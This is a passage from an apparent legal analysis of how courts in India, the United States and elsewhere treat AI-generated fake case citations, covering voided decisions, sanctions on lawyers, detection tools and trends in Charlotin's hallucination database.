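*Pooja Ramesh Singh* may itself have been a case where the false authorities made no difference. A clause in the guarantee kept it in force through any absorption or amalgamation of the guarantor company. The appeal tribunal relied on this clause to reject Singh's restructuring argument, and a court can read a contract without any precedent. The Supreme Court could have considered whether the clause was enough to decide that point. It chose not to, so a mistake that the bank swore its lawyers had not made lost the bank an order it had held for 22 months.

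The strict rule still has advantages. An appeal court that asks whether a fake case mattered has to guess how the judge would have reasoned without it. The text of the ruling may not help, because a judge who accepted a chatbot's answer could have added sensible reasons afterwards. A judge who pastes in six authorities without opening any of them may also have neglected the evidence. The losing party has good reason to doubt that such a judge considered the case properly, and that doubt will remain even if an appeal court says the result was right anyway.

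This argument is strongest where the judge had to weigh evidence or exercise discretion, because an appeal court can't easily redo that work from the written record. It is much weaker where the dispute is about what a contract or statute means. An appeal court can decide that question itself, using real authorities, and save the parties another hearing.

An American court reached a similar result without holding that any fake citation, however trivial, would invalidate a ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife asked a trial court in Georgia to reopen her divorce, arguing that she had not received proper notice. The trial court refused, in an order that relied on two non-existent cases and appeared to be the work of her husband's lawyer. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500.

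India's rule would be easier to defend if it exempted false citations that plainly did not influence the decision and required the party defending the decision to prove this. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the bank would then have had to show that the guarantee clause, along with whatever answered the point about the 2017 letter, was enough to support the decision without the six cases. The Court's reference to material with only an "indirect bearing" seems to rule out this exception.

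### Old decisions and determined losers

How long a tainted decision can be challenged depends on what the Court meant by "no decision in the eyes of the law". Mittal (2026), in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*, read the phrase to mean that such judgments are void. Indian law already treats rulings by courts without jurisdiction as void. Since *Kiran Singh v. Chaman Paswan* (1954), a party has been able to challenge such a ruling whenever somebody tries to enforce or rely on it, even in separate proceedings.

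If the same applied to fake citations, few decisions would ever be completely safe. Suppose a court settles who owns a house and the winner sells it. If the loser discovers an invented precedent in the judgment ten years later, the buyer could lose the house.

On a narrower and more sensible reading, a tainted decision remains binding until a court overturns it, and the usual appeal deadlines apply, although courts can sometimes extend them. The judges also wrote that tainted decisions "are to be set aside", which would be unnecessary if the decisions had never had any effect. This reading would also prevent people from deciding for themselves which court orders to obey, a danger that Castel foresaw in *Mata*.

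The Supreme Court has not chosen between these readings. It applied its rule to an order from 2024, so judges' decisions from before July 2026 are not exempt.

The rule also gives losing parties a strong incentive to search for false citations, which is partly good because somebody has to find them. But a party who finds one gets a new hearing even if the rest of the judgment is faultless, and the delay alone may help a debtor or a tenant facing eviction. A well-advised party might notice the fake case early and raise it only after losing on everything else. Nothing suggests that Singh did this, although the judgment mentions no challenge to the authorities before the case reached the Supreme Court.

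Worse, a party could benefit from its own fake case. Lawyers' submissions can end up in rulings, as apparently happened in the Bengaluru tax case. If the party that supplied a fake case then lost on other grounds, it could ask a higher court to set the ruling aside. The "iota" rule has no stated exception for this. Courts could refuse a new hearing to any party that introduced the false material or knowingly stayed silent about it, or make that party pay for it.

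### What has happened since July

On 2 September, in a customs case, the Supreme Court first had to decide how far its new rule extended. A customs official in Surat had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya ₹4.25 billion for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown to pay a lower tariff. *India's top court scraps $45m customs penalty over AI-hallucinated cases* (Patel, 2026) puts the fine at $45 million. Gadiya lost in the Gujarat High Court, then told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles cited in the official's order.

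Justices Dipankar Datta and Sheel Nagu checked the authorities one by one. Some did not exist or had false citations, and others were real but did not support the principle attributed to them. Applying the July ruling, the judges set aside the penalty and the High Court's decision without considering whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds, according to SCC Online's *Supreme Court sets aside ₹425.27-crore Customs penalty order* (2026). RawLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Customs Penalty for AI-Hallucinated Citations* reports that the government's lawyer did not contest sending the case back once the judges had checked the authorities.

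Gadiya may still have to pay, because a new official will decide the matter afresh. Requiring a new official improves on *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, because someone who has already imposed an enormous fine may be reluctant to admit that it was unjustified, and could write the same order again with real citations.

In Gadiya's case, the Court also widened the rule by including misread precedents in its reasons because they "appeared to be a hallucination of AI". This could cause trouble, because judges and officials often misread real precedents without using AI, and appeal courts treat this as an ordinary legal error. The same mistake could therefore leave a decision standing if an official made it but invalidate the decision if a chatbot did. Appeal courts may have to guess which it was, unless the official kept a record of the research. An invented case is much easier to classify, since officials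 rarely make one up themselves.

High Courts must follow the Supreme Court's rulings under Article 141 of India's constitution, so the Andhra Pradesh High Court could not safely repeat its reasoning in *Gummadi*. But both of the Supreme Court's decisions involved more than an "iota", since the insolvency tribunal relied on six false authorities and the customs official on several. A High Court faced with one harmless fake case among a dozen genuine ones might reason that the word "iota" went further than those facts required. A larger bench of the Supreme Court could also narrow the rule, because only two judges decided each case.

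In October the Court dealt with a compilation of judgments, submitted on behalf of the appellants in a case, that allegedly included non-existent judgments generated by AI. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reports that the Court called this an "undesirable incident". According to Thyagarajan, in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*, the Court criticised the advocate-on-record (a lawyer with the right to file documents in the Supreme Court) for shifting responsibility to the clients and pretending not to know what the compilation contained.

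"Undesirable incident" is mild language for something the Court had defined as misconduct three months earlier. The Court has also remained lenient towards officials, even as it has become strict about their decisions. It ordered no inquiry into the tribunal members in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, and it left any action against the customs official to the appointing authority. Other courts have sometimes gone further. Tijoriwala's *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire* reports that the Bombay High Court has made people pay costs over fake citations.

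The Supreme Court can't easily fix this alone, because it ruled in 1998 that it could not take over the bar councils' power to suspend a lawyer's right to practise. Under the Advocates Act of 1961, a state bar council can reprimand, suspend or strike off a lawyer for misconduct, and the lawyer can appeal to the Bar Council of India. By calling unverified citation misconduct, the Court settled that it is a ground for discipline, but left the penalty to the bar councils.

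The Bar Council had already accepted the principle in a reply to Parliament, which Choudhury's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* described in June. The council said that lawyers must independently verify every statute, precedent, quotation and proposition of law that AI supplies. It said a lawyer could not escape responsibility by blaming a machine, because the machine "neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court".

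That reply did not set out what would happen to lawyers who failed to check. The committee that the Court ordered in July was supposed to fill this gap for a profession that the German broadcaster DW puts at about 1.8 million people. By early December the Bar Council did not appear to have announced a committee or guidelines. The Court had set no deadline for the Bar Council, although it had given the insolvency tribunal a target of two weeks to rehear the bank's application.

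## How are breaches punished, and how uneven are the penalties?

The Supreme Court of India said that unverified citation is misconduct but did not set a penalty for it. American judges have imposed many penalties for the same conduct, and the amounts vary widely. One lawyer paid $250, while another owes almost $96,000.

*Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide from the legal data company Vaquill, compares several court orders, and the law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a list of decisions on AI. Together, these two sources and a Florida ruling that Robinson and colleagues quote give an example of each main consequence.

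| Consequence | Case | What the court did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | *Gupta v. Safko*, Delaware, November 2025 | Refused to sanction a man whose filings appeared to be AI-generated, partly because he had no lawyer | Ropes & Gray |
| Fine | *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Fined a lawyer $2,500 | Vaquill |
| Opponent's costs | *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, Florida, July 2025 | Made a lawyer pay $85,567.75 in legal fees | Vaquill |
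| Removal from the case | *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming, February 2025 | Removed the lawyer who drafted the filing and fined him $3,000 | Vaquill |
| Suspension from a court | *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Imposed discipline that included a six-month suspension | Vaquill |
| Referral | *Russell v. Mells*, Florida, 2025 | Held that it had to refer a lawyer who cites imaginary authorities to the bar | Robinson and colleagues |
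| Loss of the case | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 | Permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims | Vaquill |

Judges often combine these penalties, and the fine may be the least serious of them. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports that the judge also found the lawyer who paid $250 inadequate to represent the class, the group of people on whose behalf he was suing.

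### Four lawyers removed from one case

In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned the lawyers on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the filings with the help of AI, and the filings also carried the signature of local counsel from Mississippi.

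Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cases they cited, four from the city's side and two from Withers's. She cancelled the trial planned for March. All four lawyers admitted that they had not checked the citations, and she gave them different penalties:

- Kathryn Williams, who wrote the city's filings, had to pay $3,500 and cannot appear in that court for two years.
- Kathleen Wilson, who wrote Withers's filing, received the same ban, a $2,500 fine and an order to take a course on AI and legal ethics.
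- The two local lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, each had to pay $1,000 and leave the case.

Aycock also referred all four for discipline. She was hardest on Williams, a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the output of its research software. Williams had used the software for a Mississippi case knowing it was not designed to cover Mississippi law. Wilson said she had not known AI could invent cases, and Aycock did not believe her.

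The penalty also affected the clients, who had 60 days to find new lawyers. If Withers neither found a new lawyer nor chose to represent himself, the court would dismiss his case. Aycock acknowledged the hardship but thought the misconduct was serious enough to justify it.

### The heaviest penalties

In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (Bush, 2026), the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to pay $15,000 each. They also had to pay the other side's legal fees and twice its other costs for three appeals about a city fireworks show. Their briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. When the judges ordered them to provide copies of the cases and an explanation, the lawyers said the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassment.

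Another federal court had already suspended Irion for five years for lying to it, and Tennessee's supreme court had censured Egli in 2017. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges never expressly found that AI had produced the citations.

*Couvrette*, the Oregon case, began as a family dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs that cited 15 non-existent cases and attributed eight false quotations to real authorities. Judge Mark Clarke called the case a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

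Vaquill breaks the total of $110,204.38 into a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 in the other side's legal fees. Stephen Brigandi, the lead lawyer, owed the whole fine and 85 percent of the fees. After his opponents complained, he had filed amended briefs that removed the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases were supposed to support. Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". By June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the fine, and in July he asked the judge to cancel the sanctions, saying he had never used AI.

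A client can also lose a case because of the lawyer's breach. In February 2026, Judge Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, entered a default judgment against a company accused of trademark infringement, so it lost without a decision on whether the accusation was true. Its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had filed a brief with at least 13 invented cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words he quoted. When the judge demanded an explanation, Feldman compared legal writing to the work of ancient scribes and attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from an article about *Mata*. He then submitted another brief with another invented case.

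At the hearing, Failla asked Feldman how a quarter of his cases could be non-existent. He corrected her: it was 14 out of 60.

### What a judge has to prove

Some of the variation comes from the law. Rule 11 sets an objective standard, so Aycock could fine Ridgeway and McClinton even though she found them careless rather than dishonest. But Failla noted that federal judges in her region must find subjective bad faith before imposing Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative. Aycock had acted on her own initiative, so a judge in New York might not have been able to fine the two local lawyers for the same carelessness unless an opponent had requested sanctions.

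A court can find bad faith without a confession. Failla inferred it because Feldman either knew that his methods would probably produce false citations or deliberately avoided finding out.

American courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their processes, even without a written rule. This power allows a wider range of penalties but normally requires bad faith, which judges have made easier to establish. Aycock wrote that relying on unchecked AI output was enough by itself to support a finding of bad faith, although she looked for further evidence before using the power.

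Bush applied a three-part test, asking whether the case lacked merit, whether the lawyers knew or should have known this, and whether they had an improper purpose. He found an improper purpose because they had used the courts to seek a result the law did not allow. That reasoning could cover almost anyone who cites an invented case to support a weak argument, which would leave little difference between bad faith and carelessness.

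The judges in *Whiting* needed the inherent power because Rule 38, the appeal rule they also relied on, allows only damages and costs. They could not suspend the lawyers, because only the court's chief judge can do that. Other courts have strict limits on fines. The Georgia Court of Appeals imposed only $2,500 in *Shahid*, which was the most its rules allowed, as Lagesen (2025) noted in the Oregon appeal *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*.

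Judges rarely have to establish that anyone used AI. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit explained that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a document that cites a false authority, so it generally does not matter whether a machine or a person invented the authority.

### What raises or lowers the penalty

Judges often mention how many fakes they found, but the number explains little about the size of the fine. The table shows the fine per fake in some cases, using figures from Aycock's order, Rovini and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog that reported a fine on a self-represented party named Kimmel. It leaves out legal fees and fines for other misconduct.

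| Who paid | Fine | Fakes | Fine per fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimmel, without a lawyer | $2,900 | 29 | $100 |
| Lawyer in *LeTennier*, New York | $5,000 | 23 | $217 |
| Lawyer in *Noland*, California | $10,000 | 21 | $476 |
| Williams, in *Withers* | $3,500 | 4 | $875 |
| Lawyer in *HoosierVac*, Indiana | $6,000 | 6 | $1,000 |
| Wilson, in *Withers* | $2,500 | 2 | $1,250 |

The fine per invented case tends to fall as the number of invented cases rises. This suggests that most judges set a fine for the lawyer's conduct as a whole, and that citing one invented case already accounts for much of that fine.

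Lawyers' conduct after they are caught seems to matter more. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) dealt with two lawyers responsible for the same false citations. The senior lawyer, from New York, had fired a new colleague who used AI, but did not explain why she had failed to check that colleague's work. Her local co-counsel promptly admitted his error and took a course. He had to send the decision and his AI policy to a local bar association but paid no fine, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026).

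Other courts have made the same point in writing. The judges in *Fletcher* said they would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. According to *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), a magistrate judge in *HoosierVac* recommended a $15,000 fine, but the court reduced it to $6,000 because the lawyer had made an effort to educate himself.

The harm a breach causes affects the penalty mainly through legal fees. When a lawyer is ordered to repay an opponent's fees, the amount depends on how many hours the opponent's lawyers spent and what they charge, so two equally careless lawyers can owe very different amounts. Fees made up 86 percent of the total in *Couvrette*.

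People without lawyers usually pay less than lawyers do. Kimmel's judge charged $100 for each false citation and warned that the rate would double for any more, while a Michigan court charged another self-represented party $200 each. But courts are not always this lenient. The Tenth Circuit dismissed Rashonna Moore's appeal.

### Two similar New York cases

*Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, compares *Flycatcher* with *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*. Both lawyers cited invented cases, received a warning, submitted more and played down the problem, but the outcomes differed widely. In *LeTennier*, the state's first appellate sanction for misusing generative AI, the lawyer paid $5,000 for the false material and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and his client paid $2,500. In *Flycatcher*, Feldman's client lost its case.

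Candour partly explains the difference in penalties. The lawyer in *LeTennier* eventually conceded that someone had used AI to prepare the papers, whereas Failla concluded that only a few of Feldman's answers were true. The stage of the case also mattered. The bank had already won against LeTennier, so he had no undecided claim for the court to take away. New York's state rules also cap the sanction at $10,000 for each occurrence of frivolous conduct. The number of invented cases can't explain the difference, because *LeTennier* involved more of them.

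These differences justify a heavier penalty for Feldman, but they are a weak reason to impose it on his client. Failla weighed five factors before entering judgment: bad faith, harm to others, a pattern of misconduct, failure to correct it and the risk of more. Her reasons on each concerned Feldman's conduct, and she relied on the general rule that a party is bound by its lawyer's acts. The Sixth Circuit did not sanction Whiting himself because it had no evidence that he took part in the misconduct. LeTennier, who may have written some of the false material, paid far less than a default judgment is likely to cost Affable.

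Local counsel have received equally uneven treatment. The Delaware example comes from Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

| Where | What the local lawyer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors | No fine, although two colleagues received $3,000 sanctions |
| Pennsylvania | Failed to check the citations but admitted this promptly | Had to circulate the decision |
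| Mississippi | Ridgeway and McClinton did not review filings that carried their signatures, then accepted responsibility | $1,000 fine each, removal and referral |
| Oregon | Timothy Murphy did not sign the briefs and left them to Brigandi | $14,205.66 towards the opponents' fees |

Murphy paid the most, despite being the only one of these lawyers who had not signed the filings. There were some good reasons for this, since a local rule required Murphy to "meaningfully participate" and Clarke had already warned the lawyers about breaking local rules. The difference in penalties between the other three states is harder to justify. Ridgeway reviewed every citation in her side's filings and reported herself to the Mississippi Bar, but she still lost the case and received a referral. The cancelled trial may have counted against her, but a lawyer in her position could not have predicted the result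 from the decisions in Delaware or Pennsylvania.

### Should courts publish a scale?

Oregon's Court of Appeals has come closest to a fixed scale of penalties. In *Ringo*, decided in December 2025, Chief Judge Lagesen ordered a lawyer to pay $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each misquotation of a case or misstatement of the law. His brief contained two invented citations and one misstatement of the law, so he owed $2,000. The court considered these rates reasonable for a first offence.

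Lagesen did not explain why the penalty for a false quotation is twice that for an invented case, but one good reason is that a false quotation attributed to a real case is harder to detect. The Fifth Circuit has observed that AI errors now often take this form, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026).

The same court used the scale again in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the brief in *Doiban* had at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations:

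15 × $500 + 9 × $1,000 = $16,500

The judges reduced this to $10,000 because the lawyer had explained the error in detail, introduced new office procedures and responded before the court published the scale.

Clarke used the same rates for Brigandi's fine but saw a weakness in them. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer who knows the rates might decide that paying $500 for an occasional fake case is worth the hours saved. Clarke therefore added the opponents' legal fees.

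Many judges prefer to keep their discretion over penalties. AI guidelines from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma (2026) provide for sanctions "proportionate to the conduct at issue". Aycock noted that the Fifth Circuit had no uniform framework and examined each lawyer's role separately. A rigid scale of fines would penalize a lawyer who reports a mistake immediately as heavily as one who lies about it. It would also not account for whether the fake case supported the main argument or a minor point, or whether the fine would ruin the person paying it.

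But discretion has made penalties hard to predict, even when the same judge decides them. Six months before *Withers*, Aycock ordered another Mississippi lawyer to pay more than $20,000 (Bloomberg Law, *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps*, 2025). Appeal courts do little to reduce these differences because they give trial judges considerable freedom to choose a sanction.

Oregon's approach in *Doiban* and *Couvrette* is a reasonable compromise. A published rate gives lawyers a rough idea of what carelessness will cost, and judges can lower it for honesty or raise it for concealment. Legal fees address Clarke's objection because lawyers cannot predict their size.

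### Do fines work?

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco concluded that fines were not enough. Lawyers from a large firm, Butler Snow, had cited cases invented by ChatGPT while defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. Manasco reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were effective, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to show her order to their other clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases.

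The firm had argued that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanction. She wrote that reducing it would encourage lawyers who are already confident about the law to use AI without checking its output. Williams made a similar argument in Mississippi, and Aycock rejected it by quoting Manasco.

Bush also thought that the "continuous stream of cases" showed that smaller fines were inadequate. Growth in AI use weakens this evidence. Robinson and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. If four times as many people use AI, false citations could become more common even if fines have made each user more careful. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught, which a larger fine does not change.

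Wilson's conduct is more worrying. In March 2026, two months after apologising to Aycock in court, she filed two documents containing invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. A public hearing and a judge's questions had not been enough to make her check her work. Aycock had not yet fined her, so the episode does not show that fines fail.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

England's High Court did not include an ordinary fine among the main responses it listed in *Ayinde*, so English judges rely more on costs orders and referrals. Sarah Forey and the law centre paid less in costs than many American lawyers have paid in fines, but Forey also faced a regulator with power over her career.

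Canadian courts have taken a similar approach to lawyers. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), the Supreme Court of British Columbia made a lawyer personally pay costs after she cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented in a family dispute. It refused the other side's request for special costs, a harsher award, because she had not intended to deceive. In Quebec, however, a judge fined a self-represented man C$5,000 in *Specter Aviation v. Laprade* (2025). That is more than many American lawyers have paid, though he had no professional duty to know how AI works.

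In Australia, a federal judge in *JNE24 v. Minister for Immigration* (2025) ordered a lawyer to pay A$8,371.30 in costs for citing four non-existent cases. The judge also referred the lawyer to the Legal Practice Board of Western Australia.

### What regulators do with referrals

Regulators have published few outcomes, and those also vary. One Australian referral ended in a caution. Another led to restrictions on a Victorian solicitor who had given a family court judge a list of cases that did not exist. In August 2025, about a year after the judge referred him, the Victorian Legal Services Board barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' trust money and required him to work under supervision for two years.

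Colorado's disciplinary judge acted sooner, approving the suspension of Zachariah Crabill in November 2023. Crabill had used ChatGPT for a court filing and, as in the court cases, made the mistake worse by lying about it. He falsely blamed an intern when the judge hearing the case questioned his citations. Vaquill reports that he was suspended for a year and a day but had to serve only 90 days if he completed two years of probation.

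State bars usually keep the early stages of an investigation confidential, so it is hard to tell what most other American regulators have done. Aycock sent her order to the bars of Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, and Clarke sent his to the Oregon State Bar. Neither referral guarantees a penalty, and lawyers who read about one cannot tell whether it led to a suspension or a private letter.

Courts can restrict lawyers without waiting for a regulator. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *Lnu*. The judges said the discipline was severe because of a "repeated failure of candor".

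A sanction in one case can also keep a lawyer out of a later one. In May 2026, Justice Kenneth Salinger of Massachusetts refused to let T. Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer, appear in his court because a federal judge had sanctioned Morgan in *Wadsworth* the year before. Salinger wrote that Morgan had not shown he had learned from his mistakes, according to Calvert.

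## How are breaches found, and how many are missed?

A court can punish a false citation only if somebody finds it. The opposing lawyer often finds it, and sometimes a judge, a law clerk or an appeal court does.

### Who finds the fakes?

The opposing lawyer has the strongest reason to look for fake cases, because finding one discredits the other side's argument. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to a New York bankruptcy court to admit citation errors in an emergency motion. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, had spotted the errors and raised them with Sullivan & Cromwell. The letter also listed errors in earlier submissions. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell had policies on AI but had not followed them.

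Opponents also miss many fake citations. They have little reason to open a case cited for a point they accept, and a self-represented opponent may not know how to look one up. Judges sometimes hear urgent applications with no opponent present. Even when an opponent does find a fake, the judge may never learn of it, because the filer can withdraw the paper during Rule 11's 21-day waiting period.

Judges and their clerks sometimes find errors themselves. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how Jerry Edwards, a federal judge in Louisiana, found seven invented or misrepresented quotations in one motion. A law clerk had already caught other false quotations in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer had then asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it.

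Few judges have time to check the citations in every filing. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the opposing lawyer had supplied. Bloomberg Government reports that she wrote that her division, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI citations.

An opponent's complaint can lead a judge to check a filing's sources. In a May 2026 order that Folsom quotes in an online newsletter, Judge Stacey Neumann reviewed the sources cited in two filings after the defendants objected to the filings. She found cases that did not support the arguments, quotations she could not locate and wrong page references.

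If somebody appeals, the higher court may catch a false citation that the lower court missed. But appeal judges may trust the ruling below, as India's insolvency appeal tribunal did when it repeated six false authorities. In New York, by contrast, appeal judges preparing for a hearing noticed at least three cases in the plaintiff's brief that appeared to be fictitious and ten more that misrepresented the law, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

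### What software can and can't catch

A simple database lookup will show if a cited case does not exist or if its citation belongs to a different case. To find other kinds of error, a person or program needs the text of the decision, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations*.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI models can find citation errors in legal writing. They took 1,000 passages from American appeal briefs written before 2022, put errors into half of them, and added 300 AI-written statements of what real cases had decided. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors in the test portion. It caught 95 percent of altered quotations and 83 percent of misdescribed holdings, but only 53 percent of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

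GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, and only 41 percent of the items it flagged were among the test's errors. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was right about 76 percent of what it flagged but found only 63 percent of the errors. Stronger models have come out since. But a court using the same model would probably see a higher share of false alarms than the researchers did, because errors are much rarer in real filings than in a test where half the passages contain one.

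Gaps in free databases cause some of these false alarms. A lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions, missed 132 of the genuine citations in the test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds of those as false. A self-represented party who relies on free sources could make the same mistake and accuse an honest opponent of inventing a case.

The hardest error for people to catch is a real case cited for an argument it does not support. The case will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a case is still good law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that it may also survive a quick skim if it concerns a related area of law. The Fifth Circuit has observed that AI errors now often appear as false quotations or misstatements of law. If better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, courts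 will find a smaller share of the errors.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Most published figures on fake citations come from one database. Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on the problem. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

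Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* sets two main conditions for an entry. A court or tribunal must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and it must find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and describes these as a judgment call.

The database therefore counts court decisions, including many that ended in a warning. Bloomberg Government reported that it held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334.

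Most entries involve people without lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the data in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59 percent) involved self-represented parties and 587 (39 percent) involved lawyers. The proportions were nearly the same in October 2025, when Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court* found 160 cases involving self-represented parties and 114 involving lawyers.

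The number of cases involving lawyers has grown quickly. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90 percent of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list that includes suspected and disputed cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of his 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers. He warns that the figures can't be used to tell how often each group makes errors. The same caution applies to the American figures, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

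### Is the problem growing or shrinking?

In June 2026, AFP reported from Charlotin's data that hallucinations in court filings had increased eightfold in a year. In November, Robert reported that they seemed to be decreasing. Charlotin had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

Both reports can be right because they compare different periods. The eightfold rise is for the year to June 2026 compared with the previous year, when courts had written few such decisions. The decline took place within 2026, so even the lower monthly figures are far above those of early 2025.

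The database's totals over time show the same change of pace. They come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Charlotin's page, Vaquill and Robert.

| Period | Cases added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 16 December 2025 | 541 | 87 |
| 16 December 2025 to 17 May 2026 | 765 | 153 |
| 17 May to 10 October 2026 | 729 | 152 |
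| 10 October to 23 November 2026 | 150 | 104 |

These figures count cases by the date Charlotin added them, whereas the quarterly figures group them by period. The number of additions stopped growing around the start of 2026 but did not fall until the autumn.

Late additions probably explain much of the difference. Excluding the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database now has 944, but it held only 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The third quarter of 2026 is only 86 cases below the first quarter's current count, so late additions could shrink or erase that part of the decline. The fourth-quarter figure is even less reliable because it is so recent.

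The rapid growth has therefore ended, and a decline is likely but not yet certain. Even a flat count would be an improvement if more people are using AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

### Why the number of fakes is unknown

A fake citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, the judge thinks it worth discussing, the decision is available to the public, and Charlotin or one of his contacts finds it. If the case settles first, the judge may never write about the fake. A judge who can't find a cited case may also ignore it and rule on the rest of the argument.

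A change at any of these stages can alter the count without any change in what people file. If judges get used to fake citations and stop writing about them, the database will show a decline. In late 2025 Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much", and fatigue may cause him to miss more cases.

Access to decisions also affects comparisons between countries. In June 2026 the United States had 1,116 of roughly 1,600 entries, followed by Canada with 173, Australia with 74 and Britain with 59. Charlotin's coverage is particularly strong for the United States because court information is easier to obtain there. A country may have few entries because its lawyers are careful or because it publishes few of its decisions.

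Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or one in about 41,000. Clio, a legal software company, acknowledges that the true number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include lawsuits in which nobody used AI. The ratio covers only fakes that somebody found and a court wrote about, so the rate at which people file them could be far higher.

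Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right about the number that courts discuss. To estimate how many they miss, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings and check whether every citation is real and supports the argument. No such study appears to exist for ordinary court filings.

### Must opponents report a fake?

American judges increasingly expect lawyers to look up the cases cited against them and report any fakes, although Rule 11 does not require lawyers to check an opponent's papers.

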